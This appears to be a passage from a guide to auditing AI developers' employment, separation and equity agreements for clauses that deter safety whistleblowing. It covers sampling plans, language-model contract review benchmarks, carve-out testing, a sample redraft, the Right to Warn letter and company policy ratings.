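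In a very large population, removing one file hardly changes the share of defective files among the rest, so the formula simplifies to (1 − p)^n, where p is the defect rate. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, the auditor needs the smallest n that makes this value 5% or less. At a defect rate of 5%, that is 59 files.

| Defect rate | Files to read from a very large population | Files to read from 900 |
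|---|---|---|
| 5% (45 of 900) | 59 | 57 |
| 2% (18 of 900) | 149 | 137 |
| 1% (9 of 900) | 299 | 254 |

The number of files an auditor needs to read depends much more on how rare the defect is than on how many files there are. *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a sample of 225 for 500 items with five errors. At the same 1% rate, the auditor would need to read 254 files out of 900, and never more than 299 however many there are. If only one of the 900 files were defective, the auditor would have to read 855 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

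If the auditor reads 254 files and finds no defect, they can report with 95% confidence that fewer than nine of the 900 are defective, but not that none are. The same arithmetic applies when the auditor later samples the people who should have received a correction notice.

### Groups to read in full

Suppose that six of the invented developer's 900 leavers, all safety researchers, signed side letters with a lifelong ban on criticism. A random sample of 60 files would miss all six letters about 66% of the time, and the auditor would have to read 353 randomly chosen files for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But only 45 of the leavers worked on safety, so the auditor could find all six letters by reading those 45 files.

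The auditor could also sample within the safety group, where reading 17 files would give a 95% chance of finding at least one letter. Finding one would show that the problem exists, but probably not how many people it affects. The auditor would need to read only 28 more files to learn exactly who is bound.

Dividing a population into groups of similar items is called stratification, and each group is a stratum. Under AS 2315, auditors should examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, and sample only from the rest. In a review of deterrent clauses, this applies to four groups:

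- Safety staff are the most likely to know about a danger.
- Executives often negotiate their own terms, so their agreements may not follow a template.
- Dismissed employees may have a claim against the company, which gives it a reason to pay for their silence.
- Known critics give it the same reason, whether they criticised the company publicly or inside it.

To identify critics, the auditor should start with public statements and signed open letters, and let other people come forward. This is safer than asking the company for a list of people who have raised concerns, which could expose someone who reported in confidence.

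The table shows a possible plan for the invented developer. It counts each person once, in the first row that fits.

| Invented developer's leavers | Files | Files to read or trace |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 45 | 45 |
| Executives | 15 | 15 |
| Dismissed employees | 60 | 60 |
| Known critics | 5 | 5 |
| Others with a one-off agreement or no record | 35 | 35 |
| Everyone else | 740 | 57 |
| Total | 900 | 217 |

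This plan requires reading fewer files than the random sample of 254 and covers the people most likely to have something to report, but the auditor learns less about everyone else. If the 57 files contain no defect, up to 36 of the other 740 leavers could still have a defective agreement. Reading 257 of the 740 would reduce that maximum to six. The choice depends mainly on how much the auditor worries about an ordinary engineer or recruiter who happened to learn of a danger.

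The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British sampling standard, allows auditors to project a sample's results only to the stratum it came from. Reviewers therefore cannot use a high defect rate among safety staff to estimate the rate among recruiters, or 57 clean recruiter files to conclude that the safety team's files are clean.

It is better to trace all 27 leavers with no record and report the outcome separately, because both standards generally count an item as a deviation if the auditor can't examine it. A random sample of 60 of the 900 leavers would include at least one of the 27 about 85% of the time, and the resulting deviation might reflect only lost paperwork.

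### Random, targeted and discovery sampling

AS 2315 and ISA (UK) 530 are financial audit standards, so they do not bind someone reviewing employment contracts. They are still useful because they set out what an auditor may conclude from each way of choosing files.

| Method | How the auditor chooses | What a clean result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | By chance | An upper limit on the defect rate | A small sample often misses rare defects |
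| Targeted selection | By judgement about where defects are likely | A conclusion about the files the auditor read | No conclusion about the other files |
| Discovery sampling | By chance, with enough files to catch a rare defect | A defect rate below a low limit set in advance | Needs many files and doesn't usually estimate the rate |

Targeted selection isn't sampling under the FRC's definition, which requires every item to have a chance of selection. It is still the best way to find the six side letters, but the auditor has to avoid projecting the result to people outside the group.

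Financial auditors who sample at random often accept more defects than a contract reviewer should. In a PCAOB example, an auditor willing to accept a deviation rate of up to 5% tests 60 items, finds no deviations, and may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. Many such deviations cause no error in the final figures, but a 5% rate in the hypothetical developer's files would mean 45 people with a defective agreement.

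Some compliance reviewers start with an even smaller sample. Haney describes a "probe sample" of, for example, 30 payment claims. The analyst might end the audit there if the error rate is no higher than a threshold such as 5%. This can save a lot of work when the errors are small overpayments, but it would be a bad rule here because a random sample of 30 from the 900 files would miss all nine defective ones about 74% of the time.

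Discovery sampling suits deterrent clauses better because it is designed for rare but serious problems such as fraud. The auditor decides which defect rate would be intolerable, then reads enough files to have a good chance of finding at least one defect if the rate is that high. For the invented developer, an intolerable rate of 1% gives the sample of 254.

Both standards also allow auditors to choose a sample size by judgement instead of a formula. But according to AS 2315, a properly designed sample of this kind will ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical sample, so using judgement does not justify reading only 20 files. The auditor may need help if the plan has several strata with different sample sizes. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) advises auditors who use complex statistical concepts to consult a sampling specialist.

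### Reading everything with a language model

The invented developer has 3,900 current and former staff in scope, and a language model can read all their files. That removes the risk of leaving a defective file unopened, but the model may still misread one. AS 2315 calls the risk of such errors nonsampling risk. It applies to human auditors too, who can examine every item and still miss a problem.

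Finding a clause is the simplest task for a model. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 commercial contracts and 41 types of clause, including nondisparagement clauses. The most dangerous error for an auditor is when a model says a clause is absent from a contract that contains it. The four proprietary models made this error at rates of 1.1% to 7.2%, and one small open model at about 30%. Two models that the researchers compared in detail scored close to zero on some rare types of clause, which is a concern because an unusual restriction on speech might appear in only a few agreements.

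These models date from mid-2025. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so they probably make fewer errors. The open models in the test were also small, which matters because a company may insist that personnel files stay on its own computers, where the auditor could run only an open model.

Judging a clause is harder than finding it. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) applied 95 rules from one company's guidelines to five real nondisclosure agreements. A reviewer who approved everything would have been right 86.5% of the time on average while finding no problems. An auditor should therefore ignore a supplier's claim of "90% accuracy" and ask for recall, the share of real defects that the system finds. Precision, the share of its flags that are correct, indicates how much time people will spend on false alarms.

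When Malik and colleagues gave the model GPT-4.1 the rules and a contract and simply asked for a verdict, its recall ranged from 57% to 82% across the five contracts and its precision from 18% to 50%. It was also inconsistent. A single run gave the right answer 76% of the time, but all ten runs were right for only 69% of the decisions.

Their own system, PolicyGuard, breaks each rule into narrow yes-or-no questions. The model answers them from the contract's text, and fixed logic turns the answers into a verdict. With the same model, recall rose to between 66% and 96%, and precision to between 48% and 84%. The system got 92% of the decisions right on all ten runs. The test covered only one company's rules and five contracts, but the method is easy to copy.

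The SEC checklist's question about award waivers, for example, splits into two:

1. Does the employee give up money from a government proceeding?
2. Does any sentence preserve whistleblower awards?

The file is defective if the first answer is yes and the second is no. The model should quote the sentence that supports each answer so that a reviewer can check it. It should also read the employee's whole file at once, not one document at a time.

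A more recent test shows that strong models still overlook a lot when the question is open-ended. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) asked models to review clauses from Japanese model contracts on behalf of a client. Claude Opus 5.5 raised 48% of the points on checklists that the researchers drew from the official commentary. The smaller specialised model raised about half as many, and did worst on clauses unfavourable to the client. The checklists also included negotiation points that a reviewer could reasonably leave out, so Opus would not necessarily miss half of all deterrent clauses. The result is still a good reason to ask specific questions instead of "Is anything wrong with this contract?"

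Models might also overlook a missing carve-out because they would predict one from the rest of the agreement. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Models were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers. They were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% right when the parties had chosen something unusual. This is only weak evidence about review, because predicting a hidden term is a different task from reading a visible one. But an auditor is looking for departures from normal terms, which the models predicted least accurately.

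Human reviewers also make mistakes. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that Vals AI compared four legal AI tools with a group of lawyers on seven tasks, and that in many cases the tools did as well as the lawyers or better. *A Two-Stage Architecture for NDA Analysis* (Begnini, Vicente and Souza, 2026) describes manual analysis of nondisclosure agreements as slow and error-prone because their format and style vary so much. For the invented developer's 3,900 files, the best plan is probably to have a model read everything and people check its work.

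Before the main review, the auditor should test the model on planted defects. Malik and colleagues tested their system in a similar way, rewriting compliant passages to break each rule and checking whether the system detected the violations. An auditor can delete the carve-out from some sound agreements, shorten the signing deadline in others, and count how many changes the model finds. If it finds 59 out of 59, it probably misses fewer than 5% of defects of that kind, although real defects may be harder to spot than planted ones. If the company under audit makes language models, the auditor should use another company's model.

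### Testing the files that the model did not flag

Suppose 500 of the invented developer's 3,900 files either belong to a group the auditor reads in full or were flagged by the model. People read all 500. The other 3,400 are the unflagged pile, which contains any defect the model missed.

To test the pile, the auditor draws 300 of the 3,400 files at random and has a person read them. The reader should not know which files the model has cleared, because someone who expects clean files will read less carefully. The auditor can mix in files with known defects, which also shows how many defects the reader misses. Lawyers who search large sets of electronic documents for litigation also use statistical sampling, and EDRM (2015) provides guidance for them.

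If the 300 sampled files contain no defect, then at 95% confidence the defect rate is at most about 3 divided by the sample size, or 3/300 = 1%. By this shortcut, up to about 34 of the 3,400 files could be defective. The exact formula gives 32.

The upper limit rises quickly if the reader finds any defects. For a sample of 300, McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives a limit of 1.6% for one defect and 2.1% for two, or about 54 and 71 files in the unflagged pile.

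Even a clean test leaves much doubt about the model's recall. Suppose people confirm 80 defective files among the 500 they read. If the model missed another 34, the review has found only 80 of 114, or 70%. To show that at most five defective files remain in the pile, the auditor would have to read more than 1,300 of them and find no defect. This is another reason to have people read the safety team's files in full, however the model classifies them.

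### What to do after finding one defect

If the auditor finds a defect in the sample, there are more files to read, and GAO's sampling guide suggests extending the review, perhaps to the whole population. One error doesn't prove that the error rate has reached the limit the evaluators set, although the guide says it does. In the guide's own example, the error might be the only one among 500 items, a rate of 0.2%, which is well below the 1% limit. Similarly, if the auditor reads 254 of the 900 files and finds one defect, the 900 files could contain as few as one defect or as many as about 14.

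After finding a defect, the auditor should investigate its nature and cause, as ISA (UK) 530 requires for every deviation. If several deviations share a feature, such as a location or time period, the auditor may examine every item with that feature. In a contract review, the auditor should do this after finding a single defect, because a drafter can easily reuse the same wording.

Suppose one of the 57 ordinary files contains a side letter that forbids the employee to criticise the company. The auditor finds out who drafted and approved it, then reads every other letter from those people, searches the e-signature log for the same sentences, and checks the files of everyone who left the same team around that time.

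The company may reply that the letter was a one-off. ISA (UK) 530 treats such anomalies as extremely rare and requires additional work to establish, with a high degree of certainty, that the defect does not affect the rest of the population. Searching all the letters in the e-signature log might be enough if the company sends every agreement through that system, but a manager's assurance is not.

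The cause of a defect also affects how seriously the auditor takes it. AS 2315 distinguishes deliberate irregularities from misunderstandings and carelessness, and calls for a broader inquiry when an auditor discovers an irregularity. If a manager wrote the side letter for someone who had complained about a safety test, the auditor should recheck the files of everyone else who complained. If an assistant attached an old form by mistake, the auditor should look for other copies of it.

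When the defect is in an unflagged file, the auditor also has to correct the question given to the model. Perhaps the model did not classify "individual relief" as money from a government proceeding. The auditor rewrites the question, runs it on all 3,400 files again and draws a new random sample from the files that remain unflagged. Testing the revised question on the original 300 files would prove little, because the auditor rewrote it to catch a defect found in them.

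## Testing confidentiality and nondisparagement wording

A clause can allow an employee to report a failed safety test to a manager but not to a regulator, so the auditor tests the wording on specific cases. Each case specifies the concern, who raises it, who would hear it and the date. The auditor then asks whether the text plainly permits the disclosure.

"Plainly" means that employees can find the permission in their own documents and rely on it without hiring a lawyer. If the best answer is "probably", the auditor records a no, because an employee who guesses wrong could lose their job or face a lawsuit. A no is evidence that the clause deters people, but the clause may still be lawful.

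The date determines which agreements and policies apply. For example, an engineer who is allowed to speak to a regulator one day could lose that permission by signing a separation agreement the next.

### Six disclosures under one clause

Suppose the invented developer's confidentiality agreement contains this clause:

> Employee shall not disclose Confidential Information to anyone outside the Company, or to anyone inside the Company who does not need it for their work. Confidential Information means all non-public information about the Company. Employee shall not make any statement that could harm the Company's reputation. Nothing in this clause prevents Employee from reporting a violation of law to the SEC or another federal agency, provided that Employee first notifies the Legal Department and does not copy or remove any Company document. These duties continue after employment ends.

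Suppose the engineer from the SB 53 test cases, who was concerned about a pathogen attack that could kill 60 people, works at this company's California office. The date is 1 December 2026. Suppose also that the company plans to release the model despite this concern, and that doing so would break no law.

| Recipient | Does the clause plainly permit the disclosure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | The manager needs the test result for their work |
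| Board | No | A director may not "need" the result, and the clause does not mention directors |
| California Attorney General | No | The carve-out covers only federal agencies and violations of law |
| SEC | No | The engineer has no violation of law to report |
| Outside evaluator | No | The evaluator is outside the company, even if the company invited them |
| Journalist | No | The clause forbids both the disclosure and the criticism |

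The auditor compares each "no" answer with what the company ought to allow. SB 53 very probably protects the report to the Attorney General, so the clause is legally defective in barring it. The SEC result matters less because this concern is not about securities.

In the journalist's case, the company has an excellent reason to stop the engineer from publishing the prompts that produced the dangerous help, but a much weaker reason to hide that it is releasing a model with this problem.

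Naming the board in a carve-out can matter even though directors oversee the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says the company gave him an official warning for sharing a memo about its poor security with the board. He says OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than giving him another warning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, summarises this account and notes that OpenAI's main official reason for the firing was a leak of information.

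Changing one detail of the case can reveal other defects. If the company had told investors that the model could not help with biological weapons, the engineer might have a securities violation to report. The carve-out would cover that subject, but the engineer would have to notify the legal department first and could not attach the test results. If the engineer had already left the company, the last sentence would keep their "duties" in force without mentioning the permission, so the engineer could not be sure the permission still applied.

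The nondisparagement sentence needs its own test case. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, signed OpenAI's exit agreement. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, she points out that confidentiality agreements already prohibit criticism based on what someone saw inside a company. A nondisparagement clause therefore matters only for criticism based on public information. The auditor can imagine the engineer criticising the company's published safety framework in an interview, using only public documents. The invented clause's confidentiality terms allow this, but its ban on harmful statements forbids it.

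A full test might use two concerns, six recipients and three speakers: a current employee, a former employee and an agency worker. That makes 36 questions for each set of documents. Two reviewers should answer them separately. If they disagree about whether a disclosure is allowed, the text does not plainly permit it.

### How carve-outs fail

The most common gap for AI safety is probably a carve-out that covers only reports of legal violations. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, wants the federal bill to also protect people who report that a company has ignored its internal safety protocols. She cites employees' concerns about OpenAI's rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model in 2024. A company can skip its own tests without breaking any law, especially if it never published the protocol. The word "violation" is also riskier for employees than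 "possible violation", because it may not protect someone whose report turns out to be wrong.

A clause that lists the agencies employees may report to can leave some out. A drafter who starts from an ordinary employment template might name the agencies for discrimination, labour disputes and securities but omit the California Attorney General. Members of Congress are also easy to miss because Congress is not an agency. The drafter can fix this by permitting reports to any government body and naming specific ones as examples.

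Some carve-outs permit a report but attach a condition. Regulatory and Compliance describes a separation agreement that allowed disclosures to agencies only if the employee notified the company within one business day and let it try to limit the disclosure. This notice would reveal who was reporting, though the company might say it needed the time to protect its secrets. Wording that the SEC has cited with approval allows reports "with or without prior notice to the Company". Including such a phrase is safer than leaving notice unmentioned, because another policy may require notice.

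A carve-out may also fail to cover documents. If an engineer can describe a test but not hand over the results, the regulator has to weigh their word against the company's. Employers reasonably worry that someone could copy thousands of files and claim to be reporting a concern. A fair carve-out would cover documents that the employee obtained lawfully and reasonably believes are relevant, but not model weights or privileged legal advice.

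Sometimes the carve-out is sound but appears in a different document from the restriction, as at the company whose code of conduct and compliance manual conflicted. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the SEC has signalled that it reads restrictive wording together with other sections and even other agreements. An auditor should do the same, but should not assume that the more permissive document prevails, because an employee who finds conflicting instructions will probably follow the stricter one.

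A later contract can cancel an exception that lets employees report safety concerns. Separation agreements often state that they replace all earlier agreements. If the new agreement repeats the duty of confidentiality but not the exception, an employee who signs it may lose the exception. A drafter can write that the exception survives any later agreement, but the same parties can usually agree to change that too. The auditor therefore has to read the last agreement each person signed.

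The remaining failure is wording that only a lawyer can use. "Except to the extent that applicable law renders such restriction unenforceable" may be legally correct, but an engineer still has to find out what the applicable law is. Readers can also underestimate what a clause covers. Barnes assumed that OpenAI's nondisparagement clause could not cover reasonable or factual criticism, because suing someone for a true statement seemed absurd to her.

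The auditor can measure this problem by giving the clause and the six disclosures to employees who are not lawyers and asking which disclosures the clause allows. If five of 20 employees at the hypothetical developer think they need permission to contact the Attorney General when they don't, the clause still deters a quarter of its readers.

### A redraft

The redraft below uses "you" so that employees can see at once that it applies to them. It is an example written for the invented developer's American staff, and a company should have a lawyer check such wording before using it.

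| Redrafted wording | What changed |
|---|---|
| "You must keep the Company's non-public information confidential, except as described below." | The exception appears at the start, so nobody stops reading before they reach it |
| "You may report a danger to people, a possible violation of law, or a failure to follow the Company's safety rules. You need a reasonable belief, not proof." | Lawful dangers now count, and an honest mistake does not remove the permission |
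| "You may report to any manager or director, any federal, state or local government body or lawmaker, your own lawyer, or any evaluator to whom the Company has given access. Government bodies include the SEC and the California Attorney General." | The board, the states and evaluators are now included, and the named agencies are only examples |
| "You do not need permission, and you do not have to tell the Company before or afterwards." | The duty to notify the legal department is gone |
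| "You may include documents that you obtained lawfully and reasonably believe are relevant, but not model weights or privileged legal advice." | A report can include evidence, with a limit that protects the most sensitive material |
| "You may keep any award that a government body pays you." | The old clause did not mention awards, and another agreement might waive them |
| "You may discuss the concern publicly if you do not reveal trade secrets, security weaknesses, dangerous instructions or personal data." | This replaces the ban on harming the company's reputation |
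| "This permission overrides every other agreement and policy, and continues after you leave. The Company will not sue you or take away pay or equity because you used it." | Other documents cannot quietly narrow the permission, and former employees keep it |

The last row addresses a defect that Regulatory and Compliance describes in agreements covered by one SEC settlement. The company's confidentiality agreements set a fixed sum that employees would owe for a breach, with no exception for whistleblowers. An engineer who has permission to speak may still stay silent if the contract also imposes a financial penalty for speaking.

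The redraft clearly allows the engineer to take the pathogen concern to the first five recipients. The engineer can also tell the journalist that the company is releasing a dangerous model, but not how to get the dangerous help from it. Evaluators normally sign their own confidentiality agreements, so letting employees speak to them does not make the information public.

Many companies would accept most of this wording but resist the sentence on public discussion. If a company has adopted everything else, an auditor should report a large improvement and record the remaining restriction separately.

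### The trade-secret immunity notice

Many American confidentiality agreements contain a trade-secrets paragraph that looks like a carve-out but protects much less than it appears to. It comes from section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Congress added the section in May 2016.

The section gives people civil and criminal immunity under federal and state trade secret law in two situations. They may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include it in a court filing under seal, which keeps the filing from the public. Someone who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any document containing it stays under seal.

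Employers must give notice of this immunity in any contract signed or updated after 11 May 2016 that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. They can instead refer in the contract to a policy document that they have given the employee and that explains how to report suspected violations. "Employee" here includes contractors and consultants, so the auditor should also look for the notice in their contracts. If a contract relies on a policy document, the auditor checks that the person received it.

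An employer that fails to give an employee the notice can still sue that employee under the federal trade secret law for its ordinary losses, but it cannot collect exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment) or legal fees. It does not face a fine. The omission is therefore a modest legal defect, but it may indicate that nobody has reviewed the template since 2016.

The notice does little for the engineer with the pathogen concern, because the concern involves no suspected violation of law and the immunity does not extend to evaluators or journalists. Even an employee who reports a crime may be unprotected, because employers often sue whistleblowers for breach of a confidentiality agreement instead of theft of trade secrets. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review conclude that the immunity apparently doesn't cover such contract claims. A contract therefore needs both the notice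 and a carve-out, and the auditor should never count the notice as a carve-out.

### Labour and harassment law

Two other groups of US laws limit these clauses, though neither has much to do with dangerous models. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, other than supervisors, when they act together over pay and working conditions, which can include speaking to journalists. In its 2023 *McLaren Macomb* decision, the federal labour board held that an employer can break this law just by offering a separation agreement with broad nondisparagement and secrecy terms. By 2026 the decision was a less reliable basis for a finding, because in February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that applied it broadly, and a board with new members can overrule it. An auditor should check the decision's status before citing it.

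The laws on harassment are firmer. Under the federal Speak Out Act of 2022, courts cannot enforce a nondisclosure or nondisparagement clause in a sexual harassment or assault dispute if the parties agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. California also forbids separation agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment or discrimination, and requires the agreements to state that signers may disclose such acts. A California template without this statement probably predates 2022 or its drafter missed the change, so it may have other defects.

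### The Right to Warn letter

None of these laws gives the engineer a clear right to tell the public about the model. The best-known proposal for such a right is the open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names. The other six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter asks AI companies to commit to four principles:

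1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risk-related concerns, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity and similar benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees can also raise concerns with the public, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
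4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Until then, they should remain free to go public.

Saunders, a signatory, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that each principle covers a different kind of information. The first covers public information and personal opinions. The second covers confidential information related to a concern. The third covers the same information except trade secrets and other intellectual property, which he defines as information that would help another organisation copy the system. The fourth covers all of it. Under the third principle, an employee could reveal that managers openly say they don't care whether the company's AI makes fair decisions, because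 this would not help a competitor copy the system.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected strongly to the letter. He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist, but argued that disclosing confidential information from a leading laboratory can be "outright dangerous", even with good motives. He thought the letter would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that a narrower request to discuss risk without revealing confidential material would have been enough.

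Achiam also noted that laboratory leaders had long tolerated, and even supported, employees who warned publicly about AI, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. If safety staff reserved the right to disclose it, he expected product teams to stop trusting them and stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The company might then lose the internal criticism that had prevented some mistakes.

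Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had come to her for ethical advice on launches, even though they knew she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is good evidence that a company can welcome internal objections, but Achiam was worried about people who take their objections outside the company.

Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, argues that AI companies reassure the public mostly through voluntary commitments, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies keep them. An employee who sees a company break one may have nobody to tell except that company. Saunders adds that if the other processes are fair and responsive, nobody should need the fourth principle. In his example of proper use, an employee reports a concern anonymously, waits the 30 days the company's policy allows for a response, hears nothing, and then speaks to a reporter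 while revealing as little as possible. An employee who skips the process and posts intellectual property online would be misusing the principle.

Mowshowitz takes a position between the two sides. He denies that the letter would let anyone disclose whatever they like, but thinks its fourth principle would do more harm than good. He thinks companies should adopt the first three principles, and that only people willing to accept the consequences should disclose secrets publicly. He still considers it highly reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist employees for raising concerns.

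Achiam's security argument is convincing for model weights, unfixed security flaws and instructions for weapons, but much weaker for the mere fact that a company skipped a test. The criticism that the letter was too broad also has some merit, because the fourth principle doesn't exclude trade secrets and the letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is "adequate". Gitau and colleagues suggest that the federal bill use a more precise rule, protecting public disclosure if other reporting has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious.

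The auditor can apply the first and third principles to contract wording as tests of good practice. The redraft above follows the third principle by allowing public discussion that does not reveal trade secrets, but it does not go as far as the fourth.

### Published policies and their ratings

Employees also rely on their company's whistleblowing policy, so the auditor should test it against the same six disclosures. Outsiders can rarely do this because most developers don't publish their policies. By mid-2026, only two of nine developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had a public policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic had none in November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies. It published one a month later, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing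 Policy* (2025) calls partial because it covers only breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities.

The index rates each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, including reporting channels, protections and investigations. The table's last column comes from the index's previous edition, as reported by AIWI. It rates whether each company has clearly stated that its nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements cannot block safety reports.

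| Company | Public policy, mid-2026 | Overall policy quality, July 2026 | Statement that agreements cannot block safety reports, previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its scaling policy | 5.7 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | 7 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 7 |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 | Not rated |
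| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | 0 |

These scores depend heavily on what a company discloses. Google DeepMind scored slightly higher than OpenAI without publishing a policy, because the Future of Life Institute also counts companies' answers to its survey. The institute gives no points where it has no information, so xAI may have a better policy than its score suggests. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on some later stages of the process, such as checking whether the reporting system works.

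The last column is the most relevant to a contract review, but it rates companies' statements, not their contracts. Google scored 7 even though some DeepMind contracts contained the nondisparagement clause that staff in London were disputing in November 2026. A company's conduct can also differ from its policy. Meta's policy score was reasonable, but the index's reviewers marked the company down for actively enforcing a nondisparagement agreement.

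OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy shows how much a company can improve on paper. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the company's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The January 2026 revision expanded the policy from three pages to 13, gave the compliance team the central role, made AI safety a separate category of concern, and promised to acknowledge reports within two business days. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the revision at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when it received them.

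AIWI also notes that the revised policy doesn't commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, explain how to appeal against an outcome, or set out a separate route for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report can't tell from the policy.

Other companies have been less willing to open their policies to such criticism. The Information reports that when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish these policies, one unnamed developer sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

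AIWI warns that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. So if the invented developer's policy allows reports to the California Attorney General but its confidentiality agreement still contains the defective clause, the auditor should record a no for that disclosure unless the agreement itself gives the policy priority.

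## Testing control over employees' equity

An engineer whose confidentiality agreement plainly permits reporting safety concerns may still stay silent if the company controls whether and when they can sell their shares. The auditor therefore searches the equity documents for every decision the company can make about an employee's equity, then checks how the company has used those powers.

### From grant to cash

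Employees of a private company can't sell their equity on a stock exchange. They must wait for it to vest, pay to convert any options into shares, and then have a buyer. The company usually finds one through a tender offer, though some employees arrange private sales, which normally need the company's approval. Otherwise they wait for a stock-market listing or a takeover. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out about $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

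Options can quickly put a departing employee under financial pressure. Suppose an engineer leaves the invented developer with vested options on 10,000 shares, at an exercise price of $20, when each share is worth $200. The engineer has to pay $200,000 to buy the shares, plus another $720,000 if tax takes 40% of the $1.8 million paper gain. They might have 60 days to find the money, and they can't raise it by selling shares unless there is a tender offer in that time. If the company can extend the deadline for some people and not others, it has strong leverage over what departing employees say.

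### Seven powers to look for

| Power | Text to look for | Who usually decides | Record that would show use against a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the vesting schedule | "The Company may vary or accelerate vesting" | Board or pay committee | Faster vesting for leavers who promised silence |
| Cancellation | "Forfeited", "cancelled" or "reduced to zero", especially for conduct after leaving | Board, or the manager of a holding company | A vested holding that falls to zero soon after its owner speaks |
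| Repurchase | "May redeem at any time" at a value "determined by the Company" | Board, sometimes with an outside valuer | A buyback from critics only, or below the last tender price |
| Transfer approval | "Prior consent", with no duty to act reasonably | Legal or finance department | A refusal, next to approvals of similar sales |
| Tender offer eligibility | "Eligible holders, as the Company determines" | Board or finance department, sometimes with the buyer | An exclusion that the written rules do not explain |
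| Exercise deadline | A number of days after leaving, "unless the Company agrees otherwise" | Pay committee or personnel department | Extensions for other leavers but not for critics |
| Dismissal for cause | "As determined in the Company's sole discretion" | Personnel and legal departments | A reason that first appears in the file after the person raised a concern |

The 2023 Aestas agreement, which governed employees' equity at OpenAI, contained most of these powers. A holder needed the company's consent to transfer units, and the company did not have to be reasonable in refusing it. The company that managed Aestas decided the timing of tender offers, the price, the number of units and who could take part.

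The agreement set the repurchase price at fair market value, but a former employee would have struggled to challenge the figure. Former employees had no right to see the company's books. They could pay an accounting firm to review the financial statements once a year, but only to check whether they had received the distributions due to them. This makes the definition of fair market value very important, because a valuation that a company obtains for tax purposes, for example, is often well below the price investors pay.

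OpenAI could also cancel units retroactively. If it removed a former employee for cause, or because their membership was "materially adverse" to the company, it could date the removal to immediately after the conduct that led to it. For example, if someone criticised the company in March, received a distribution of profits in June and lost their units in November, the company could date the cancellation to March and demand the June money back.

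The auditor should read the definition of "cause" carefully because cause can trigger several powers at once. Under the SpaceX plan, it includes unauthorised disclosure. Employers and employees often disagree about why a dismissal happened, as OpenAI and three of its former researchers did in October 2026. If a contract gives the employer sole discretion over what counts as cause, the employer's account prevails unless the employee can overturn it. The auditor should look for the earliest dated record of the reason for dismissal and compare its date with the date the employee first raised the concern.

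### OpenAI's tender offers, 2024 to 2026

Goldman (2024) reports in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* that OpenAI threatened to exclude one former employee from future tender offers. Goldman also reports that the company had made it harder for former employees in general to take part in earlier offers and had penalised those who joined competitors.

OpenAI's first correction dealt only with cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May 2024 the company told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. That promise did not rule out buying units back or excluding someone from a sale. A few days earlier, Altman had written in a post quoted by Business Insider that "vested equity is vested equity,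 full stop", which would have been true even of someone who kept every unit but could never sell one.

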